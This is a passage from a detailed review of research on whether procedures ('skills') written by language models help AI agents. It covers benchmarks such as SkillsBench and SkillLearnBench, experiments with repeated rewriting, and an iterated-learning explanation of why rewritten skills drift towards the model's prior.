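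The comparison favors the experts because their packages include tested scripts, such as a program that finds the best portfolio, and agents could run scripts only in that condition. Choosing among 30 stocks involves a table of 900 numbers describing how their prices move together, and written advice can't replace a program that processes it. On the simplest version of this task, the expert package raised the score from 24.7 to 71.9, while the score with the agents' own skills was 23.6. The expert text without the scripts might have done no better than the agents' own skills. Bek and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the documents from that of the tools.

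The skills that agents wrote for themselves helped most with tasks that depend on applying rules or formulas. When agents checked portfolios against a client's rules, their score rose from 59.7 to 65.1 with their own skills and to 77.5 with the expert package. The pattern was similar when they proposed trades to repair a portfolio that broke the rules and when they judged earnings. In these three kinds of task, the agents' own skills produced 30% to 38% of the improvement that the expert packages did. These were the best three results of twelve, so luck probably explains part of the improvement, but a model may benefit somewhat from writing out rules it already knows.

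In the one-session test and in this one, agents almost always had access to their own text, and the average result changed by −1.3 and +0.5 points respectively. If the content had a similarly small effect in the two-session test, most of the 8 to 11.5 points lost there came from the set-up. The content is still the more likely reason why the models did not improve, since having their text available barely changed their results. This estimate could understate the harm done by the models' writing, because a skill in the two-session test could include a script. The solvers in 3d-scan-calc ran theirs without question, so a mistake could do more damage than it would in a page of advice.

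These results don't show how the strongest current models would do. The most recent models in the two-session test are GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Bek and colleagues tested slightly older ones. Newer models in their experiment showed no sign of benefiting more from their own skills. GPT-4.1 gained 6.8 points, while GPT-5.4 lost 2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost 4.6.

### Data-science skills and a page about office supplies

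SkillsBench lacks a control with irrelevant text of the same length. *Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?* (Huang, 2026) included such a control in a study of four kinds of data-science work: cleaning tables, writing database queries, running statistical tests and producing structured reports.

Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote one skill for each kind of work. It could research the subject first, but nobody edited the result or picked the best of several drafts. Each skill had a note on when to use it, a core procedure, worked examples and reference notes. Huang made shorter versions by deleting the examples, the reference notes or both, without changing the rest. Nine model configurations then attempted each of 56 tasks three times under each of five conditions, for a total of 7,560 runs. Huang put the skill directly in the prompt so that no model could miss it, and the models answered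 in a single response without running code.

For the control, Huang wrote skills about setting up office supplies. They had the same layout as the data-science skills and matched their length to within 1%. Testing them took another 1,512 runs.

| What the model received with the task | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 68.3% |
| Full skill | 67.5% |
| Core procedure only | 67.5% |
| Core procedure and examples | 68.5% |
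| Core procedure and reference notes | 67.3% |
| Office-supply skill | 66.9% |

No version of the skill produced significantly different results from the task alone (the smallest p-value was 0.396). The full skill scored 0.6 points higher than the office-supply text, with a confidence interval from −2.2 to +3.4. The full skill also made the input about four and a half times as long, so users would have paid more without a measurable benefit.

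The irrelevant office-supply text lowered the pass rate by 1.4 points, a difference that could easily be chance. *Guardrails Beat Guidance* suggests that merely having instructions makes an agent work more carefully. If that were a general effect, the office-supply text should have raised the pass rate. The result is only weak evidence against the suggestion, because a model that answers once has fewer chances to be careful than an agent that can run tests and check its work.

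Although the average stayed flat, the pass rate in table cleaning fell from 57.1% to 50.8% with the full skill, and this drop may be real. One task required filling in missing ages with the median. The reference notes recommended forward-filling, which copies the previous value in the column, and the model followed the notes and failed. Like the millimetre assumption, the advice was reasonable in general but wrong for this task.

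Huang tried to fix this by adding a sentence telling the model that the task's instructions override the skill. Across the models and tasks, the full skill had turned a pass into a failure in 23 cases, and the added sentence repaired 12 of them. But it also caused 8 new failures and undid 4 of the skill's successes. The pass rate in table cleaning rose only to 51.6%.

Guo and colleagues, whose experiment has models rewrite experts' skills, cite this result alongside SkillsBench as evidence against model-written skills. It deserves less weight than a reader might give a result from 7,560 runs, because most of the tasks left little room for a skill to show an effect. Without a skill, the models passed 97.6% of the reporting tasks and 88.9% of the database queries. Only 17 of the 56 tasks had a pass rate between 30% and 80%. A skill has more room to help where agents usually fail. Zhong and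 colleagues selected such tasks for SkillLearnBench and did find a gain from skills written in a single pass.

The experiment also had no expert-written skill, so it is impossible to tell whether a good skill would have helped with these tasks. The models are old too, with GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro among the strongest. Each skill covered a whole field of work, whereas skill writers in the SkillsBench tests could write for a single task.

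Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote all the skills, so only one of the nine configurations tested a model on procedures it had written itself. Gemini passed 69.6% of the tasks without a skill and 67.9% with the full skill, a difference of one task. With the core procedure and examples, it passed 76.8%, four tasks more than with no skill. That was its best result across the four versions, but it may well be due to chance.

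### Skills written after a success

The results look better when the model writes its skill after solving the task. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MUSE-Autoskill*, had GPT-5.5 attempt 75 SkillsBench tasks without skills in three harnesses: Codex, Claude Code and their own, MUSE-Autoskill. When an attempt succeeded, the agent turned its record into a skill, then attempted the same task five more times with that skill. The average score rose by 2.7 points in Codex, 1.8 in Claude Code and 6.5 in MUSE-Autoskill. Expert-written skills raised it by 12.7 to 13.7 points.

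Lin and colleagues warn that testing a skill on the task it came from may overstate the gain. They found no expected answers in the 50 skill packages from MUSE-Autoskill, but some contained file names, folder paths or numerical ranges from the original run. A procedure that works once may also be unsound. On hvac-control, a task about regulating temperature, the skill included a calibration routine that had worked once, and the pass rate fell from 80% to 20%.

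The agents could write skills for only 44 to 47 of the 75 tasks, because they had no successful attempt to work from on the rest. On the tasks they wrote skills for, Codex scored about the same with its own skills (75.8%) as with the expert's (76.6%), and MUSE-Autoskill scored higher with its own (85.2% against 81.2%). On the remaining tasks, the published averages imply that all three agents scored at or near zero without skills and about 25% with the expert's. For Codex, almost all of the advantage of the expert's skills therefore came from tasks it had never solved by itself.

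## Do model-written procedures help other models?

A model that has never solved a task has no successful attempt to turn into a skill, but it might still benefit from a skill that another model wrote. The most thorough test of this is SkillLearnBench, in which six models wrote skills for a single solver. The solver scored 10.2% without a skill, 28.7% on average with skills from the five other models, and 74.5% with human-written skills. Model-written skills can help another model, although the solver's score had little room to fall because Zhong and colleagues kept only tasks that their agent rarely or inconsistently solved alone.

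### How SkillLearnBench works

The solver was always Claude Sonnet 4.6, with up to 100 turns per attempt, so differences in its score come from the skills or from chance. Six models wrote the skills: three Claude models (Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6) and three Gemini models (3.1 Flash Lite, 3 Flash and 3.1 Pro), listed from smallest to largest within each family. Sonnet 4.6 therefore both wrote skills and was the solver.

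Zhong and colleagues used 20 tasks, of which they adapted 17 from SkillsBench and wrote three themselves. The tasks include filling in court forms, translating code from Python to Scala and calibrating a simulation of a lake. Each task has two to six versions, which they call instances, and there are 100 versions in total. The versions differ in their data, parameters or wording, but the same procedure should work for every version of a task. An author saw one version, without its solution, and wrote skills that the solver then used to attempt every version. This is a fairer test of reusable advice than the model-written condition in SkillsBench, where authors wrote for the exact problem the solver would face.

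Each task had to be hard without a skill but solvable with one. The agent or a stronger model had to pass every version at least once with the human-written skill. When the human skills from SkillsBench did not work well enough, Zhong and colleagues revised them by adding guidance on the hard part of the task, removing skills that agents rarely used and rewording descriptions that agents overlooked.

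Zhong and colleagues tested these changes on Sonnet 4.6, so the human skills suited the solver unusually well. In SkillsBench, for example, the expert's skill for the Scala translation task slightly lowered the average pass rate. After Zhong and colleagues added detailed advice on number formats to that skill, Sonnet 4.6 passed both versions of their task, which it had failed without a skill. The 74.5% score is therefore a demanding standard for a model that writes its skill in one pass.

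They measured each skill at three levels. For the text, a judge model (GPT-5-mini) scored how much of the necessary content it covered, how easily an agent could execute it, and how safe it was. For the solver's behaviour, they recorded what share of the skills it used and how closely its steps matched those of a successful run with the human skill. For the outcome, they checked whether the work passed the verifier and counted the tokens it took.

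The models wrote skills in four ways. In the one-shot condition, a model wrote the skill in a single pass. With self-feedback, it revised the skill once after trying the task. With teacher feedback, it could revise the skill up to twice after failed attempts, using hints from a model that had read the human-written skill. In the skill-creator condition, it wrote the skill in a single pass, guided by Anthropic's skill for writing skills.

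### Results for the six authors

The table gives the solver's accuracy with each author's skills. The last column is the plain average of the four methods.

| Author | One-shot | Self feedback | Teacher feedback | Skill creator | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.33% | 26.50% | 34.00% | 16.67% | 26.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 38.83% | 31.33% | 34.83% | 19.50% | 31.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 28.17% | 31.50% | 34.00% | 30.50% | 31.0% |
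| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 19.33% | 31.50% | 15.17% | 22.00% | 22.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.67% | 27.67% | 29.00% | 38.50% | 31.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34.33% | 38.00% | 17.83% | 36.83% | 31.7% |
| All six | 30.44% | 31.08% | 27.47% | 27.33% | 29.1% |

All 24 combinations beat the score of 10.17% without a skill, and none came close to the 74.50% with human skills. Zhong and colleagues report that even the best method covers only about 45% of the gap between these two scores. They do not show the calculation, but the figure matches Sonnet's one-shot result:

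(38.83 − 10.17) / (74.50 − 10.17) = 28.66 / 64.33 = 0.446

The 45% result is the best of 24, and it comes from the only author model that also used the skills it wrote. The best result from a different model, Gemini 3 Flash with the skill creator, covers almost as much of the gap (44%). But the best method averaged over all six author models, self feedback, covers only 32.5%, so 45% considerably overstates how much of the gap model-written skills typically cover.

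Small differences in the table mean little. The solver attempted each version once, and each author wrote only one set of skills per task with each method. If the solver repeated its 100 attempts, a score near 30% could easily move by four or five points. A new set of skills could move it further.

### Do stronger authors write better skills?

Zhong and colleagues conclude that stronger models do not reliably write better skills. The averages support this, except that the smallest model in each family did worst. In both families, the middle and largest models did almost the same. Within a single method, the larger model can even do worse. In the one-shot condition, Opus scored 10.7 points below Sonnet.

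They suggest that stronger models write more precise but more rigid skills. In their example, the task is to find the earthquake farthest from the boundary of the Pacific plate. Opus wrote the plate's name, a data column's name and one map projection into its skill. Other versions of the task are about Africa or the Caribbean, so these details hindered the solver. Sonnet wrote an instruction to look for the right column among several possible names, which also works when the data changes.

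The example is plausible, but it cannot explain much of the result. It comes from the teacher-feedback condition, where Opus and Sonnet differ by only 0.8 points. If the models writing the skills often tailored them to the version they had seen, the solver should also have done better on that version than on the others. Zhong and colleagues found that it did about equally well on the seen version and the others with all four methods. They conclude that the skills lack some of the knowledge that every version of the task requires.

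A procedure can help a model even when a smaller model wrote it. One-shot skills written by Haiku 4.5 roughly tripled the score of the larger solver, Sonnet. This doesn't show that Haiku's skills contained information Sonnet lacked, because Sonnet's own one-shot skills helped even more. Some of the benefit may come from having a written plan before starting.

### Well-formed text with missing content

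Haiku's one-shot skills were almost as clear and complete as human ones when judged on their own terms. The judge gave them 51.5 out of 100 for executability, which combines completeness, precision, consistency and reusability, and gave the human skills 53.0. The two scored within about three points of each other on each component. But Haiku's skills covered only 41% of the key points the judge had extracted from the human skills, while the human skills themselves covered 93%.

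Coverage favours the human skills, because the judge took its key points from them and from a successful run that used them. A model that describes a different method gets no credit for it, even if the method works. Coverage can also miss useful details, as it did in a task that involves counting coins, enemies and turtles in a video game. Skills written with teacher feedback had the lowest coverage on this task (49%) but the highest accuracy, 53%, compared with 40% for the human skill and 20% for each of the other methods. In the skills that Zhong and colleagues compared, the one-shot skill described how to match images but left the solver to choose the matching threshold, while the skill written with teacher feedback included a threshold that worked.

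In another task, the solver must adjust the settings of a lake simulation until its water temperatures match real measurements. With the skill-creator skills, the solver used almost all of the guidance and followed the reference procedure slightly more closely than it did with the human skill, but it passed only 17% of the time, compared with 80% with the human skill. The model-written skills described the search for settings correctly, but the human skill also included code for running the search and calculating the error. With the model-written skills, the solver had to write that code itself within its limit of 100 turns and 30 minutes.

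Across the whole benchmark, about a third of the human-written skills included scripts, while at least 98.9% of the skills from each model-writing method contained only instructions. Some of the human-written skills' advantage may therefore come from tested code, as it did with the expert packages in FinSkillBench.

### Do extra rounds of revision help?

In one small test, revision helped when a teacher knew the answer. Zhong and colleagues extended self feedback and teacher feedback to four rounds on three office tasks, with Sonnet 4.6 writing the procedures. With self feedback, accuracy rose after the first revision and then fell sharply. Coverage stayed flat, and the solver's steps moved further from the reference procedure. With a teacher, coverage rose and accuracy kept improving through the fourth round.

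Their explanation is that a model revising alone has no new information, so it rearranges its text without filling the gaps. The teacher had new information because it had read the human-written skill and the details of each failure. So the improvement comes partly from human expertise passed on indirectly, even though the teacher could not dictate the solution.

The main results complicate this account. On the same three tasks, averaged over all six authors, the solver scored 43.9% with one-shot skills, 53.5% with self feedback and 30.9% with teacher feedback. Teacher feedback did worst even though it gave authors two rounds of expert hints. One possible reason is that its prompt has the author write the first skill from the task description, without running commands or opening files, while authors using the other methods could explore the environment first.

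The effect of a teacher also varied between model families. With a teacher, all three Claude authors scored at least 34%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro fell to 17.8%, about half its one-shot score. After the teacher's hints, Gemini's skills covered fewer key points than its one-shot skills did, and the solver used only 41% of them. The four-round test used a Claude author, so its result may not hold for other models.

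### Why do one-shot skills help here but not in SkillsBench?

In SkillsBench, agents did worse with model-written skills than with none. This contrasts with the result in SkillLearnBench, possibly because the two experiments differ in several ways. The published figures allow a rough check on most of these differences.

The results of SkillsBench and SkillLearnBench do not differ mainly because of the writing model's ability, since Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote skills in both, each time with the help of Anthropic's skill creator. Its score fell by 11.5 points in SkillsBench, where it wrote for itself, while Sonnet 4.6's score rose by 26.7 points in SkillLearnBench, where Gemini wrote for Sonnet.

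Access to an example doesn't explain the contrast either. The models that wrote skills in SkillsBench could also read the task and inspect its files, and their skills only had to work on that one problem. In SkillLearnBench, showing Sonnet more versions of three office tasks made its one-shot skills worse. The solver scored 56.7% when Sonnet had seen one version, 23.3% when it had seen three and 27.8% when it had seen five. Zhong and colleagues think that models write broader and shallower advice when they see several versions.

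A difference in the instructions could matter more. Li and colleagues told the models writing procedures not to solve the task directly, whereas the one-shot prompt in SkillLearnBench has the model write its skills and then solve the task with them. A model that meets an error while solving the task might go back and correct its skill. No published comparison isolates this effect.

The choice of tasks explains part of the contrast. Without skills, Sonnet 4.6 passes 33.5% of attempts in SkillsBench but only 10.2% in SkillLearnBench. Skills could therefore lower the second figure by at most 10.2 points, which is less than Gemini's loss in SkillsBench. On 13 of SkillLearnBench's 20 tasks, the solver never succeeded without a skill, so a skill could only help or make no difference. One-shot skills raised the average on those tasks from zero to 24%.

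The other seven tasks better show what happens when a skill can do harm. One-shot skills raised average accuracy on these tasks from 29% to 42%, so the low starting point cannot explain the whole gain. Accuracy rose on four of the seven, stayed level on one and fell on two. It dropped from 40% to 7% in travel planning and from 33% to 11% in sorting a folder of mixed documents. All four writing methods lowered accuracy on both of these tasks. Zhong and colleagues infer that a fixed procedure hurts performance on open-ended tasks. However, the starting scores for the two tasks come from only 5 and 6 attempts, so the true losses could be much smaller.

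The solvers also differed in how often they used the skills. Sonnet used 91% of the skills that Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote with the skill creator. But in the SkillsBench attempts that Li and colleagues examined, most solvers in Codex and Gemini CLI apparently never opened their skills, so those skills could not have helped.

If anything, Sonnet seems worse at using written advice than the solvers in SkillsBench were. Expert skills raised its SkillsBench score by 13.6 points, compared with 18.2 to 24.8 points for the three configurations that were also tested with their own skills. The harnesses differ, so this comparison is imperfect. A cleaner test would give both sets of solvers the same model-written skills and put the text in the prompt so that no solver could overlook it.

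### From strong authors to weaker solvers

Transfer matters to developers because a company could use an expensive model to write a skill once and then run a cheap model with it many times. Hugging Face's *We got Claude to teach open models how to write CUDA kernels!* (2026) describes an attempt to do this. CUDA kernels are small programs that run on Nvidia's chips, and writing them takes specialist knowledge. Claude Opus 4.5 built one while people instructed it, checked its work and added links to documentation. The record of that session could then be turned into a skill for other models.

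In the clearest success, a Claude-written skill of about 520 tokens raised the score of GLM-4.7-Flash, a small open model, from 40% to 85%. The skill also helped some other open models, such as Kimi-K2-Thinking, but not all. An earlier, simpler skill based on existing documentation made some models perform worse or use more tokens. Opus itself scored about the same with Claude's skill and used more tokens. This result doesn't support Hugging Face's claim that a skill that works on weaker models "will definitely work on stronger ones".

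The tests were also easy to pass by copying from the skill. Claude wrote both the tests and the skill, and each test checks whether the answer contains a certain piece of text. One test calls for a configuration file for Nvidia's H100 chip and checks for "9.0", which appears in the skill. The gain shows that a small model can find a fact in a skill and repeat it, but not that it can write a kernel that runs.

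A weak model may also fail to benefit because the skill leaves out steps that a strong model takes without being told. In *Skill Transfer*, Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave a strong and a weak agent the same skill and compared what the agents did. In their opening example, the strong agent inspected its input and verified its result, though the skill mentioned neither step. The weak agent skipped both steps and failed.

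To measure such differences, they have a model turn each run into a sequence of labelled steps, such as preparation, the main action or a check. They then match the two sequences in the way that gives the lowest total penalty. A step with no counterpart adds 1, and a pair that matches only in part adds 0.5 or 0.75. Dividing the total penalty by the combined number of steps in the two runs gives a score from 0 to 1. In one of their examples, two five-step runs have a total penalty of 4, so the score is 4/10 = 0.40.

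Lan and colleagues then rewrote the skill to include what the weak agent had missed and kept the version that scored best on separate graded tasks. The weak agents' pass rates rose significantly on three benchmarks, and the strong agent improved too. This is consistent with the missing steps having mattered, though the rewriting also corrected steps that the weak agent had performed badly or in the wrong order. Missing steps might also help explain why stronger authors gain so little in SkillLearnBench, though nobody has tested this directly. A model that checks its input automatically has little reason to write that step down.

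Skills transfer more reliably when they contain code that has already run. *SkillCraft* (2026) tests how well agents use tools. Four models each worked on eight hard tasks and created skills, which were stored operations that an agent could call with its own inputs. Each model then attempted the tasks with each of the four sets of skills, and every model completed every task when it used Claude's. The test was small, and it reused the tasks that the model that created the skills had already worked on.

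Skills that a model has refined over graded attempts also often transfer to other models. According to *SkillAdam* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini kept 81.3% of GPT-5.5's score on average when it used skills that GPT-5.5 had refined. Here too, skills from a stronger model are not always better. *WikiSkill* (2026) reports no reliable advantage for them, and in *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (2026), skills based on weaker models' runs transferred better than those based on stronger models' runs. According to that paper, imperfect runs are useful material for a procedure, perhaps because they reveal mistakes that a strong model would never make.

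## What do experts write that models leave out?

If a well-organised skill can still lack what the solver needs, the simplest explanation for why models use skills better than they write them is that experts include information a model would leave out. That information would then provide most of the skill's benefit. The low coverage scores in SkillLearnBench are consistent with this explanation, but they only compare one finished text with another. A stronger test would take a working expert skill, remove what a model would not have written, and measure how much less the skill helps.

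Guo and colleagues had models rewrite experts' skills repeatedly without feedback, tracked which parts disappeared, and then put the lost parts back.

### Thirty rewrites without feedback

Six models took part: GPT-5.6-Luna, GPT-6.1-Sol, Claude Haiku 5.5, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, Qwen3.7-Plus and Qwen3.8-Flash. In each round, the researchers gave a model the current text of a skill and one sentence naming its topic, and asked it to look for problems and improve the text. The model saw no tasks or results while rewriting. Each new version became the input for the next round, for up to thirty rounds. The same model then attempted tasks with the rewritten skill, so it could have adapted the text to its own needs.

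Most SkillsBench tasks come with several skills, so a separate model chose the most relevant one for each task in advance. Only the SKILL.md file changed, not any of the expert's scripts. Two further tests used LogicBench, which has 760 questions on logical reasoning, and MedCalc-Bench, which has 1,100 medical calculations based on patient notes. In both, the prompt contained the whole skill and the model gave a single answer.

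The average pass rate on SkillsBench fell from 40.2% with the original skills to 25.7% after thirty rewrites. About half of the loss came from the first rewrite. One model, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, did slightly better after one round, but by the thirtieth every model had lost at least 10 points. Accuracy on LogicBench fell from 86.2% to 71.4%, about the same as without any skill. On MedCalc-Bench it fell from 89.7% to 78.7%, below the 81.1% that the models scored without a skill. Guo and colleagues did not test the models without skills on SkillsBench, so it is unclear whether the rewritten skills there were still better than nothing.

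The models attempted each SkillsBench task only once with each version of the skill, so chance could have affected the results. When GPT-5.6-Luna repeated the comparison sixteen times, the rewritten skills did worse every time, averaging 26.7% against 39.9% for the originals. It solved 14 tasks at least once with the original skill but never with the rewritten one, and the reverse happened on 2 tasks. Rewriting had made some tasks almost impossible for the model, as well as making its success less consistent.

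### Measuring what a model would have written anyway

To find out what the rewrites had removed, Guo and colleagues estimated each model's prior for each skill using the ten skills that the model wrote from the topic alone.

They first compared whole documents by their words, giving more weight to distinctive ones such as commands and parameter names. They scaled the distances so that 1 is the average distance between two of the model's own ten skills. The experts' skills started at 1.37 on average, then were at 1.19 after five rewrites and 1.22 after thirty. Rewriting therefore made the text more like what the model would have written, but this change stopped early while the pass rate kept falling. Because the measure covers the whole document, it can't show whether a single decisive line has been lost.

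They therefore split each expert's skill into items. Every heading, list entry, paragraph, code block and table is one item, as is the opening block with the name and description. The SkillsBench skills contain 6,605 items. A judge model, GPT-5.6-Luna, then read all the items of a skill beside one other document and answered one of two questions:

- Does this self-written skill state the same content as the item? The number of yes answers, from 0 to 10, shows how readily the model writes the item unprompted.
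- Does this rewritten skill keep the item in full? A rewording counts as kept. An item counts as lost if the rewrite drops it, changes what it says, or weakens it, for example by making a required step optional.

In the invented freezer skill, all ten self-written versions might tell the agent to sort the readings by time, but probably none would mention that the sensor reports -99.9 when it fails. The first item would score 10 and the second 0. Guo and colleagues describe an item that scores 0 as outside the model's prior. Between 42% and 52% of the SkillsBench items were outside the prior, depending on the model.

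Averaged over the models and benchmarks, 84.2% of the items found in all ten samples remained after thirty rewrites, compared with only 23.1% of those found in none. Claude Haiku 5.5 kept 37% to 56% of the items outside its prior, depending on the benchmark, and Qwen3.8-Flash kept 5% to 16%, but all the models kept familiar items far more often. Unfamiliar items rarely returned once removed. Of the SkillsBench items that the first rewrite removed, 6% of those outside the prior were present again after thirty rewrites, compared with 30% of the rest.

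These figures depend on a judge that was also one of the six rewriting models. Two other models repeated the judging on 20 tasks and found similar gaps. The main judge marked nothing as lost when the rewrite was secretly replaced with an exact copy of the original, and marked only 1.3% of the items as kept when it was replaced with a skill for a different task. Ten samples also seem to be enough. When GPT-5.6-Luna wrote thirty more skills on each topic, an item absent from the first ten appeared in only 1.1% of the new ones on average.

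Different models also leave out much the same things. An item outside one model's prior was outside another's 82% of the time, compared with the 48% expected if the omissions were unrelated, and 1,866 items were outside the priors of all six models. This may be one reason a skill from a different model closes only part of the gap to an expert's.

### Putting the lost items back

The evidence so far shows that the pass rate and the number of unfamiliar items fell together. To test whether losing those items caused the decline, Guo and colleagues restored lost items to the skills from the thirtieth round. They first deleted any passage containing a weakened or altered version of a lost item, so that the skill would not contradict itself. They then restored only the unfamiliar items in one version, only the other lost items in a second, and all the lost items in a third.

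| Benchmark | Original | After 30 rewrites | Other lost items restored | Items outside the prior restored | All restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillsBench | 40.2% | 25.7% | 30.1% | 34.5% | 35.8% |
| LogicBench | 86.2% | 71.4% | 75.0% | 80.4% | 80.6% |
| MedCalc-Bench | 89.7% | 78.7% | 80.0% | 83.1% | 84.4% |

On SkillsBench, restoring the items outside the prior recovered 8.8 points, and restoring the others recovered 4.4. The published counts imply that the first group had about 2,550 items per model and the second about 1,430. Since the first group was about 1.8 times as large, an unfamiliar item was worth only slightly more than a familiar one.

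Repeated runs with two of the models are more favorable to the hypothesis. For GPT-5.6-Luna, unfamiliar items (those outside the prior) recovered 10.4 points and familiar items recovered 3.2. For GPT-6.1-Sol, the figures were 7.9 and 2.9. These models got back about 1.5 and 1.6 times as many unfamiliar items as familiar ones, respectively, so each unfamiliar item recovered roughly twice as many points as a familiar one.

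Guo and colleagues controlled for length directly by deleting about 23% of the words from the original skills, either entirely from items outside the prior or entirely from the rest. Deleting from items outside the prior lowered the pass rate by 4.6 points, while deleting from the rest raised it by 0.6. The content explanation predicts a difference in this direction. But the experiment used two models and one attempt per task, and the difference between the two deletions amounts to seven tasks for one model and two for the other.

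The clearest result comes from company policies rather than skills. In the τ²-bench test, an agent serves the customers of an airline or a shop and has to follow the company's written policy. Thirty rewrites of the policy cut GPT-5.6-Luna's pass rate from 64.0% to 25.6% and GPT-6.1-Sol's from 72.6% to 18.9%. Restoring the items outside the prior raised the rates to 48.2% and 37.8%, while restoring the other items had almost no effect. A company can set its rules as it likes, so an agent has to read them and can't rely on general knowledge. If an expert's skill consists largely of such local facts, that would explain why a model can't write it.

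### Marking the items instead of rewriting them

If the unfamiliar items account for much of a skill's value, an agent might do better by paying more attention to them. Guo and colleagues built SkillDiff on this idea. It keeps the expert's wording and puts a bold tag in front of every item outside the model's prior, except headings and the opening block. It also adds a note at the top with instructions to include the marked procedures, parameters and exceptions in the agent's plan as written, without simplifying them to a generic approach. GPT-5.6-Luna's skills received 31 tags on average.

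The pass rate on SkillsBench rose by an average of 4.8 percentage points, and all six models improved. Together they had 25 more successes in 522 attempts. GPT-5.6-Luna accounted for 11 of these and Qwen3.8-Flash for one.

The gain may have little to do with which items SkillDiff marks. The note by itself might make an agent follow its instructions more closely, and the experiment had no condition that tagged familiar or randomly chosen items. Tagging an equal number of other items would settle this with little extra effort.

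### Why repeated rewriting drifts towards the prior

A theory from linguistics predicts this kind of drift. Children learn a language from people who once learned it themselves, a process linguists call iterated learning. *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) examines what happens to a language after many such steps. Its result applies to any chain in which each learner infers something from the previous learner's output and produces output for the next.

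Call what a learner infers a hypothesis, h, and what it observes the data, d. For a skill, h could be the method that the author has in mind and d the text about it. Before reading, the learner gives each hypothesis a prior probability P(h). After reading, Bayes' rule gives the posterior probability:

P(h | d) = P(d | h) · P(h) / P(d)

Here P(d | h) is the chance that someone who holds h would write d, and P(d) is the average of that chance over all hypotheses, weighted by the prior. Griffiths and Kalish assume the learner draws its hypothesis at random from the posterior. If a method has a posterior probability of 70%, the learner adopts it 70% of the time.

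Now suppose that at some point in the chain the chance of each hypothesis equals its prior probability. Each text d then appears with probability P(d), and the chance that the next learner adopts h is:

Σ_d P(h | d) · P(d) = Σ_d P(d | h) · P(h) = P(h)

The first step substitutes Bayes' rule, and P(d) cancels. The second step holds because the probabilities of all the texts that a holder of h might write add up to 1. So once the chain matches the prior, it stays there. It also converges to the prior from any starting point, as long as every hypothesis can eventually lead to every other and the chain doesn't cycle. The prior influences every step, unlike the first author's text, which is a single piece of evidence.

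A small example with invented numbers shows how fast this can happen. A model gives a generic method a prior probability of 80% and the expert's method 20%. Whoever writes the text conveys the intended method 90% of the time and, through vague or careless wording, the other method 10% of the time. A reader whose text points to the expert's method gives that method a probability of:

(0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.18 / 0.26 = 69%

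If the text points to the generic method, the expert's method gets only 0.02 / 0.74 = 2.7%. When the expert is the author, the first reader therefore adopts the expert's method with a probability of 0.9 × 69% + 0.1 × 2.7%, or about 63%. A reader whose author holds the generic method moves to the expert's method only 9% of the time. Applying these two rates again and again gives:

| Number of rewrites | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
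|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the expert's method survives | 100% | 63% | 43% | 32% | 23% | 20% |

The chain ends at 20%, the prior probability, whichever method it starts with. Each reader correctly combined the text with its own expectations, but together they erased nearly everything the expert had contributed.

Similar drift occurs in people. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) describes an experiment in which each participant learned a mathematical relation from the previous participant's answers. Within one to four generations, the answers settled on a straight rising line, whatever the original relation was.

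### Where rewriting departs from the theory

The theorem does not apply directly to the rewriting experiment, because several of its assumptions fail. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024), which uses chains of this kind to measure what models expect, warns that neural networks are far from ideal Bayesian learners. This may matter less than it seems, because according to *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, learners that do not follow Bayes' rule show the same dynamics, which require only imperfect learning followed by imperfect reproduction.

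The assumption of random sampling matters more. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) distinguishes models that choose at random, in proportion to their beliefs, from models that choose deterministically. In the example above, a learner that always picks the more probable method would follow the text, because 69% beats 31%. The chain would then settle at an even split, and the prior would have no influence. But if texts were less clear, and 30% of them conveyed the wrong method, the prior would decide everything. The learner would pick the generic method whatever it read, and the expert's method would disappear at the first rewrite. With a learner that samples, the expert's method ends at 20% in both cases.

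In the theory, each learner has to reconstruct the hypothesis from evidence. A model revising a skill can see the whole document and copy lines unchanged, which slows the drift. If the error rate were 1% instead of 10%, the expert's method in the example would still have a 32% chance of surviving thirty rewrites.

Slow drift alone would bring the skills steadily closer to the model's own, but in the experiment the distance stopped shrinking after about five rounds and never reached 1. The models probably copied some of the unfamiliar content almost every time and discarded the rest early.

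Finally, the models were told to find problems and improve the text, which encouraged changes even where nothing was wrong. They also had a target length, so whatever they added probably displaced something. A model told to change only what it could show to be wrong might have lost much less. The theorem is therefore best read as describing the direction of the drift, and it applies only while nothing outside the chain corrects the text, as test results can by rejecting a bad edit.

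### Writing from outside documents

If models write poor skills because they lack content, they should do much better when they can look the content up. *SkillAlchemy* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a pilot on all 87 SkillsBench tasks, using two official tools for writing skills, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. When the skills were written without web access, agents scored 1.4 points lower than with no skill, much like the earlier results for self-written skills. When the skills were written with web access, agents scored 5.5 points higher than with no skill.

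That is a gain, but the better of the two tools still scored about 14 points below the experts' skills. Wang and colleagues attribute this gap to two problems. First, a request rarely mentions the requirements that cause failures, so a search based on it misses them. Second, a web page usually mixes general advice with details of one case. Their method, SkillAlchemy, has a stage for each problem and a third stage that writes the file.

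In the first stage, a model works out what to look up. It treats the specific values in the request as variables, which for "a 7-day family trip to Europe" are the duration, the kind of traveller and the destination. It then builds pairs of cases that differ in one respect, such as a family and a solo traveller on the same trip, and searches for evidence that the two need different treatment. Other pairs add a failure or constraint that the request left out, or compare the task with a similar one. A difference becomes a requirement only if the sources support it.

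In the second stage, the model groups its findings by the decision they inform and decides how broadly each candidate procedure applies. A procedure becomes a general instruction if the evidence supports it, no unresolved finding contradicts it, and it holds beyond a single case. A procedure supported in only one setting goes into the skill as an example tied to that setting. The model leaves out everything else. In the third stage, it writes the skill in a format derived from good public skills, without adding any advice.

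Wang and colleagues ran four combinations of model and harness, five times per task. Every automated method had web access.

| Skill | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.9% |
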